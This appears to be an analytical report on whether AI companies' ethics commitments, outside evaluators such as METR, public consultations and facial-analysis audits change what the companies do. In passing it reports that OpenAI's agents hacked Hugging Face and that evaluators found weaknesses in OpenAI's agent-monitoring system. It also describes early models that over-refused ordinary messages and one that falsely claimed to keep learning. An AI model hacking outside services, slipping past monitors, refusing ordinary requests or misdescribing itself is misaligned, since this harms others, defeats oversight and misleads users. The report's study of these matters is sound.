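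Ali and colleagues' 25 interviews point to more specific obstacles. Technology companies organise work around product launches, so ethics comes second to the launch date. They reward teams for improving metrics, and ethical harm is hard to quantify. They also reorganise often, so ethics specialists lose the contacts and knowledge that made them effective. People who raised concerns took some personal risk, and those from marginalised backgrounds felt this most.

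The obstacles reinforce one another. In a hypothetical case, an ethics specialist finds two weeks before launch that a tool for sorting job applications ranks older applicants lower. The product manager's bonus depends on the launch date and the number of customers. The specialist has no accepted figure for the harm, so the manager offers to fix the problem in the next version. Three months later a reorganisation moves him to another product, and his promise lapses. Nobody has rejected the specialist's finding, and the company may even have recorded the ethics review as complete.

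She would have had a better chance if she had joined the project while engineers were still choosing the data, or if the launch had required her approval. It would also have helped if a large customer or an age-discrimination law had required the same fix. This fits what staff told Ahlawat and colleagues about presenting ethics as product quality or compliance. A public promise may help her argue for the fix, but the interviews suggest that authority over the launch would help her more.

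These findings are more persuasive because three research teams separately reached similar conclusions. But their samples share a weakness, because people who agree to discuss AI ethics for an hour probably care more about it than their colleagues do. They may also notice their defeats more than a product manager would. A manager might remember the same review as a useful conversation that led to several small changes.

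Insider testimony may make companies look either better or worse than they are. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The public found out because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and then talked to Vox. Others with similar complaints may have signed and kept quiet. Current employees also have reasons to be discreet, since many hold shares and want to keep their jobs. Unhappy employees are more likely to leave and talk, but some of the unhappiest may be legally or financially unable to talk, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

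For this reason, testimony is better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens. One credible account is enough to show that a communications department can delay a paper, but even ten from people who resigned would not show that companies delay most papers.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Partners outside a company see less than its employees do, but they can judge whether dialogue with it changes what it does. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to influence how companies behave, and resigned in October 2020 after about a year. Access Now wrote in its letter that it had learned from the conversations but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It added that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

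Access Now's account is firsthand evidence on the tenet promising open research and dialogue. According to Access Now, the dialogue took place and the companies went on as before. But this is one member's judgement, and Access Now could not see every discussion inside the companies. An executive might have heard an argument at a Partnership meeting and acted on it months later without saying where it came from.

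Access Now's departure also partly reflects a disagreement about what the Partnership was for, which better meetings would not have solved. Access Now wanted governments to ban facial recognition and similar technologies, and it objected that the members' radically different views led to outputs it could not use. It concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support such a ban, according to VentureBeat (2020). The Partnership includes companies that sell facial recognition, so it could hardly have supported a ban by consensus. Even when it joined, Access Now had said that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards as well.

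The Partnership on AI described 2020 very differently in its report on the year. Its acting executive director pointed to successes in "consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration" among partners with diverse views. Agreement among members does not answer Access Now's specific charge, which concerned whether the member companies had changed anything. Both accounts could be right, because such a group can most easily agree on documents that require little of anyone.

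### Outside evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, some outsiders could see far more than any Partnership member ever had. The main example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models for severe risks rather than for bias or effects on jobs. Its contracts are still the clearest evidence of what companies will let outside researchers say.

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive, such as details of training, or could help malicious actors. An evaluator can read this information and tell the public what conclusions it supports. Anthropic cannot veto METR's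 reports under the new arrangement, but it can require redactions.

Anthropic presented METR's access as following from two promises it had made in September 2026, its own commitment to stronger outside assessment and the White House accord. But METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The promises therefore can't have started the access, though they may have deepened it or made it harder to withdraw.

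OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators have been more troubled. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Critics said this was too short. In a separate three-week pilot, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

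Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The three said working with outside groups was part of their jobs. OpenAI said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*), but it did not publicly describe what they had done.

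There is too little public evidence to say who was right. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company could reasonably want to protect. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. They may have been hiding something, or just using a common privacy setting. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, pointed out that California law protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but generally not those who go to private groups or the press. Whoever was right, OpenAI employees now have a good reason to check with a lawyer before answering an outside evaluator's question.

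In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can also be serious, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has released it.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of how these terms work. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

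METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, although METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

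Some of the published evidence allows a partial check. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can argue for the lower figure, but they can't examine the private evidence that persuaded METR of the higher one.

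Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to assess from outside, because commercial and safety motives would lead to the same decision. A method that makes AI research twice as fast would be very valuable to a competitor, and publishing it would also be dangerous if faster progress is dangerous.

The amount of redacted text is also a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report. The acceleration team had also seen raw data and talked to staff, so its review contained more for Anthropic to redact.

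METR depends on the companies for this access and could lose it by offending them. It says Anthropic did not pay it for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledges similar help from other developers. Its published record offers some reassurance. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. It had access to five passages redacted from the public version and gave its opinion of each redaction.

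Shortly before the new access began to produce results, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can compare accounts with agreed rules, but METR had to weigh evidence that it said had several plausible interpretations. When experts disagree about what evidence means, other experts need to see it. On this view, redaction does more damage in AI than in a settled field, even if the evaluator is completely honest.

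Private access revealed one thing that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but to less than double the earlier pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but omitted how close that estimate was to a doubling.

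Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have prompted the statement, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over a misleading filing.

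## Public consultation tested on models

In 2023 Anthropic trained a chatbot on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and compared it with another trained on rules that Anthropic's staff had written. Unlike insiders' accounts, an experiment like this can test whether the views of people outside the company affect a model.

Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say in new technology. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, suited public input because it steers a model through written principles. A chatbot produces two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Training on many such choices moves the chatbot towards the kind of answer the grader picks. The principles are in plain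 English, so people who know nothing about programming can write them.

### How votes became principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues report that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not allow them to balance the sample by race.

People could take part only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants submitted more nonsense. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But participants had to meet a stricter test than that, which excluded people who may well encounter a chatbot at their bank or clinic without ever having read about one.

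Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 before adding a new one. The group produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Participants couldn't discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was more like a survey that respondents helped write than a citizens' panel.

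The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not satisfy, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that some of the removals were debatable. One participant had wanted to keep AI from people with criminal records, but this view about who should have the technology did not fit in a list of rules about how a chatbot should answer.

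The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then got a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.665 and fail. A statement supported by 86 per cent of the larger group and 85 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.731 and pass, even though about 86 per cent of all participants support both statements.

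This partly answers the criticism in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process involves a kind of majority rule. A minority can block a statement if it is large and votes in a distinctive way, but not if it is small and spread across both groups. If 4 per cent of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.92, however badly it might affect the objectors.

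The scoring also favours rules that few people would dispute. Two statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, failed because the two groups disagreed about them. A developer probably needs public guidance most on questions like these, but the finished constitution offers little.

The researchers set the cut-off at the 95 highest-scoring public statements because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they wanted to stay close to a length they knew would work in training. After merging similar statements by hand, they had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version.

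### The request about disability

One of the 75 can be traced from the vote to the training. Participants submitted three statements about people with disabilities, asking that AI be accessible to them, adaptable and flexible, and understanding. None of the researchers' 21 starting statements mentioned disability, so the idea came from the public. At least 72 per cent of each group must have agreed with each of the three statements, because the product of two shares can't be higher than the smaller share.

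The researchers combined the three statements into one sentence, then reworded it as an instruction to pick the answer that was "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

In training, a prompt might come from a user who says she is blind and asks what a sales chart shows. One answer describes the colours of the bars, and the other gives the figures in order. Under the principle, the grader picks the second, and the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to answer that way in future. The principle can only have this effect if some of the training prompts are relevant to it. The researchers used the same prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic later thought was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had few relevant prompts.

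### How the two models differed

Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small model Anthropic sold at the time. The researchers kept the data, settings and random seeds the same, so any difference between the models should come from their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
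| Helpfulness, as judged by people (Claude Instant 1.2 = 0) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Stereotype bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with the opinions of US political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

The public's constitution therefore did not make the model less capable. The main gain was on BBQ, a test of questions that the given facts can't settle. A question might mention two job applicants, one of them in a wheelchair, and ask which was unqualified. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks the wheelchair user has relied on a stereotype. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small, though it was larger for disability and physical appearance.

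Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a third model without the disability principle. Several of the public's principles also call for objectivity, and a model that is quicker to say it can't judge may do better on BBQ for that reason alone. The political test gives some support to this explanation. The public's model gave answers less like those of every political group, apparently because it declined to answer more often.

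Both models gave answers closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Rules from a roughly representative sample of Americans did not measurably change that balance, perhaps because the scoring had removed the most divisive statements.

People also rated the two models for harmlessness, but the published result doesn't make clear which did better. The models were 22 points apart, which on this kind of scale means that people would prefer one over the other about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues treat the score as harmlessness in their text, which favours the company's constitution, but label it harmfulness in their table, which would favour the public's.

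Some individual answers are easier to interpret. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. People who had voted for factual answers presumably wanted the public model's response. But under the public's constitution, the grader also had to prefer the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story, the public's model refused, and the other model wrote one.

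The voters probably meant that a chatbot should not frighten people who haven't asked for it, not that it should never tell ghost stories. Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes, and the public's model followed it by claiming to be continuously learning and improving. The company's model gave the more accurate answer that it couldn't learn new things after its training. Participants had no opportunity to correct these problems because they never saw how a model might apply their words.

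These answers are good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had investigated whether such models follow a specific principle.

Participants also had no say over other parts of the training that affected the models' behaviour. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful answers. The researchers fixed this by giving harmlessness data less weight in training, and Anthropic admitted that the weighting mattered far more than it had expected.

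### One principle in Claude 3

The experiment affected a product in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 models. In their system card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had added the principle about disability from the public exercise to Claude's constitution.

The accessibility principle is the clearest known case of a public consultation influencing a released model. Anthropic's earlier constitution did not specifically focus on accessibility, participants raised the subject, and the company credits the consultation by name. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have been about to add the principle anyway. But it took only one of the consultation's 75 principles, and most of Claude's constitution was unchanged from May 2023. Almost nobody would object to a rule about respecting disabled people, so its adoption doesn't show that Anthropic would accept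 a public request it disliked.

Anthropic also stated that the new principle reduced stereotype bias. The earlier experiment makes this plausible, but a proper test would compare two versions of Claude 3 that differed only in that principle, and Anthropic does not mention such a comparison where it makes the claim.

### The constitution of January 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith thank 17 outside commenters by name, including AI safety researchers, legal scholars and Catholic clergy. They also credit Claude models with first drafts of some passages. They do not mention a survey, a vote or a citizens' panel.

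The law professor Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, finds this frustrating. He argues that Anthropic showed that members of the public could help write a constitution and that the resulting model was better in some respects, but then published a 79-page document that does not mention the experiment or use any of its lessons.

The new constitution does not refer to the 2023 experiment, but some of the experiment's lessons may have reached it informally, since three of the researchers involved (Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin) also gave feedback on the new text. Anthropic has not credited any part of that text to a public vote, although it did so for the disability principle.

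Abiri also points out that if the public's constitution and the company's overlapped by about 50 per cent, as the researchers estimated, they diverged by about 50 per cent. Some of that divergence is trivial, such as the public's preferences for the response that is "more convenient" or "most worthwhile". The public's stronger emphasis on accessibility and on giving all sides of a question is more substantial.

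Consulting the public about the new document would also be difficult, because Askell and Carlsmith wrote it mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic considered the text inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that people could use. A citizens' panel could reasonably start with a short version that marks the main points of disagreement.

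### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying others to work out how to consult the public. In May 2023 it announced ten grants of $100,000 in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), and nearly 1,000 teams applied. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only how models should behave, though OpenAI recognised that democratic oversight could also help with other matters, such as AI's economic impact. Critics of corporate consultation often object that the company picks the question, as OpenAI did here. A team could use a grant to ask people what a chatbot should tell users about vaccines, but not whether OpenAI should slow down its releases.

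The teams showed that ordinary people can agree on difficult subjects. OpenAI reported in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that one team's American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. In every session, the same team also found a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, so even a popular compromise did not satisfy them.

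Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single round of voting may not be a good basis for a rule that lasts for years. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimism was associated with more support for how models behave. A company that recruits online may therefore overestimate public support for its choices. Anthropic's filter for people who already followed AI could have had a similar effect.

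Most teams also struggled to reach people with little internet access. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had difficulty transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages with speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper.

The grants affected OpenAI's procedures, one of the four levels of effect. OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. It did not report that the grants had changed a model.

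### Comparing the public's choices with the Model Spec

By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of whether the public agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part.

Each participant looked at between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt from best to worst and gave their reasons, without being asked to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the researchers compared the two rankings.

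This method avoids the problem with the scary story because people react to actual answers instead of predicting how a model will interpret a rule. Huang and colleagues had suggested showing participants examples for this reason. But the method also gives the company more control over the agenda. Anthropic's participants could raise subjects the researchers had not thought of, and they raised disability. OpenAI's participants could only respond to prompts and answers the company had selected, though they could explain their views and write their own criteria for a good answer.

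Participants and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. That is less impressive if the figure refers to pairs of answers, since choosing at random would produce agreement half the time. The figure may also be too high. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so it might sometimes have preferred the same answer as participants because people tend to like such answers, whatever the Spec required.

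Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted a change and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the change, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported it. The second method picked up a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the first missed, but it would be too slow for much larger surveys. The researchers never showed participants the final proposals, so they couldn't be sure they had understood the participants correctly.

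OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals would have clarified existing rules, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. It promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec.

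Political persuasion and erotica show why OpenAI did not adopt all of the participants' preferences. A participant may find one persuasive political message harmless, but the company has to consider what happens if someone requests a million of them, each tailored to one voter. Participants could also approve of an erotic story without having to think about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

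These are good reasons for caution, but participants overlooked the risks partly because OpenAI's study did not ask about them. OpenAI could have explained the danger of mass persuasion and let participants rank the answers again. If they had still wanted a more permissive rule, OpenAI would have had to defend its refusal on other grounds.

The sample is also small for the claims people might want to base on it. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 people would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Participants also had to read English. OpenAI acknowledged that the sample was small relative to the world's population and published the data for others to analyse.

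OpenAI has since described the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and said it is still investing in collective alignment. A change to the document could therefore affect OpenAI's models. But the August 2025 study did not compare a model before and after the changes, so the study's effect on ChatGPT's behavior is unknown.

### Deliberation at Meta and Stanford

Meta has consulted people more slowly, through what it calls Community Forums, and organised those on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants take a survey, read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and take the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how far opinions shift after people hear some arguments, which neither the Polis vote nor OpenAI's rankings could measure.

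In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, and that they could seem human, as long as people were informed. A year later, Meta held a forum on AI agents with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

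The condition about informing people is specific enough for a product team to act on, for example by displaying a notice whenever a chatbot draws on an old conversation. To show that the forum changed a product, Meta would need to identify a feature it added or altered as a result, as Anthropic did with its disability principle. A general statement that the findings inform its work would not be enough.

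In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to choose a question that suits it, but the companies may also find the results easier to ignore, because no single company is clearly responsible for acting on them.

### Interviews and dialogues in 2026

Anthropic's more recent exercises have been much larger but less closely tied to rules for a model. Its researchers built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts interviews and passes the results to people for analysis. Anthropic first tried it on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that in December 2025 the tool interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that it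 interviewed 80,508 people within seven days.

That is about 80 times as many people as in the 2023 experiment, and they came from nearly everywhere. But all were Claude users who chose to take part, so even a larger study of this kind couldn't represent people who avoid AI or can't afford it. Anthropic said the purpose was to learn how Claude affects people and how they feel about AI. The interviewer asked what people wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what they feared. The answers could guide a company's priorities, but participants did not vote on how Claude should behave.

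In separate research, Anthropic found that only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use. The company was open in publishing this. The result is a problem for every exercise described here, because an AI company kept the final decision in each.

*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions that Anthropic has also held with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these conversations will inform Claude's constitution. They are closer to expert advice than to public consultation, but one has already led to an experiment on a model. After scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

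Claude often used the tool just before taking an important step, and misbehaved noticeably less on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Anthropic presented the tool as an early experiment and did not say it was part of any product.

### Participation without power

*Going Public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) examines the obstacles to public participation in commercial AI laboratories. It draws on interviews with 12 people, some of them practitioners in those laboratories and others experts on the subject. The interviewees believed public participation could make AI more beneficial to society. But it was expensive and depended on scattered teams, and companies had little incentive to be open about it. Some worried about exploiting participants. It was also hard to decide whom to consult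 about a general-purpose technology with no single setting or group of users.

Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no decision-making power and that their input had little lasting effect on the laboratories. Their twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they took place before any of the experiments above. What happened with Claude 3 suggests that the conclusion about lasting effect was slightly too pessimistic. The conclusion about power has held up well, since Anthropic chose which principle to keep, OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and participants could not veto either company's decision.

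In its 2023 instructions, Anthropic told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", so they might reasonably have expected more influence than they had. Moderation and scoring removed most of their statements, and Anthropic reported adding only one of the resulting 75 principles to a released model.

Companies can reasonably reply that they are responsible for what their models do, that they know about risks participants may not, and that a majority can want something harmful. The critics' point about small samples also weakens the case for giving participants a veto. If 1,000 people from a survey company's list can't speak for the world, it's not obvious why they should be able to overrule anyone. Huang and colleagues were careful not to claim that their participants represented the will of the American public.

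A company could give the public more than an advisory role without giving it a veto. Before a consultation starts, the company could promise to adopt every proposal above a certain level of support unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing, which outsiders could then check. OpenAI did some of this when it discussed why it had not adopted some changes. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also released their data, which makes these exercises far more open than the confidential drafting of the Dumfries House Principles.

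Abiri would go further and give public institutions authority to decide which principles govern AI, though he accepts that the form of these institutions is unsettled. His proposal would deal with the lack of a veto, but it would no longer be a voluntary commitment by a company.

The expertise needed to train a model is a further obstacle, even for a company that wants to share power. Anthropic said its researchers might not have managed to train the two models without close help from the people who developed Constitutional AI. A citizens' group could not do this alone, however good its principles, so it would have to trust the company to train a model on them.

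### How far each exercise got

| Exercise | Behaviour document | Trained model | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vote on principles (2023) | A full public constitution for research; one principle added to Claude's | Yes, with a controlled comparison | One principle, in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants (2023–24) | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | Changes adopted for the next Model Spec | No comparison reported | Effect unknown |
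| Meta's forums on AI (2023 and 2024) | No specific change identified | No specific change identified | No specific change identified |
| Anthropic's interviews with users (2025–26) | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported |
| Anthropic's dialogues with scholars and clergy (reported 2026) | Anthropic hopes to use them | A reminder tool, in internal experiments | No change reported |

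The first row relies on two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's comparison of two research models shows that public input can change how a model behaves, because the researchers kept everything else in the training the same. The evidence that public input changed a product is Anthropic's own statement about Claude 3. The statement is credible because a reader can trace the principle back to the participants' words, but it doesn't show how differently Claude 3 would have behaved without that principle.

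A developer could produce stronger evidence with fairly little computing power by training small models, as Anthropic did in 2023. OpenAI could train one on the Model Spec from before the public's changes and another on the version from after. If the two models answered differently on the subjects that participants had disagreed about, and a released model then behaved like the second, outsiders would have good reason to believe that the consultation had changed the product.

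## Product changes that followed published research

Once a company has changed a product, nobody can run a controlled comparison on it like Anthropic's 2023 experiment. Outsiders have to infer the cause of the change from dates, company statements and what competitors did over the same months. The best attempt to do this so far concerns facial analysis software.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

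In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that label a face in a photograph as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was at MIT, and Timnit Gebru was then at Microsoft Research, so she was testing her own employer's product. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built a more balanced collection from pictures of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

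"Gender Shades" tested gender classification services from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in May 2017 and found that all three did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the paper on 19 December with the companies' names removed, then published it with the names included in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

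*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows each service's error gap, which is the difference between its highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 (points) | Gap, August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
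| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

In 2017 Microsoft's service mislabelled 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Fifteen months later it mislabelled 1.5 per cent of the women and still none of the men.

Estimating how much of Microsoft's 19.3-point fall the audit caused requires subtracting the fall at a company the audit had not named. That figure is missing because Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once. Kairos's gap was 22.5 points when they measured it. If it had been the same in May 2017, the audit would account for Microsoft's whole fall. If it had been 34.4 points, like IBM's, Kairos would have improved by 11.9 points without an audit, which leaves 7.4 points for the effect of being named. If it had been 41.8 points, the estimated effect would be zero. That starting gap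 is larger than any the first audit found, so an effect of zero seems unlikely, but the data can't rule it out.

Amazon and Kairos, the two companies not named in *Gender Shades*, were also an odd choice of control group. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after its sales to police forces became public, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the study. Kairos's founder had written an article in response. Because Kairos already knew and worried about the audit, it was a poor stand-in for a company that had never heard of it, and including it would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

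Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The researchers had not given their collection of photographs to any company, so it is less likely that the companies simply tuned their software to the test, although the paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection. IBM released its update so quickly that it may already have been preparing one. Even so, the audit probably influenced what at least two of the companies fixed and when they fixed it.

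IBM's case also shows why outsiders needed to repeat the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only faces that its software classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

IBM and Microsoft both cited their involvement in the Partnership on AI, whose tenets members endorse voluntarily, as a future source of support and accountability. But Amazon was also a founding member and had the largest gap in August 2018, while Megvii, which was not a founder, reduced its gap the most. Being tested and named fits the pattern of improvement much better than having endorsed the tenets.

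### What later audits of face analysis found

*Saving Face* (2020), a further audit, tested Amazon and Microsoft after public tests had named both for their gender classification and both had released updates. Of the tasks in the new audit, gender classification showed the smallest differences between groups for each company. This makes the original finding more credible, because Amazon, which lagged before it was named, seems to have improved afterwards. However, the 2020 audit used different photographs, so its figures for Amazon cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

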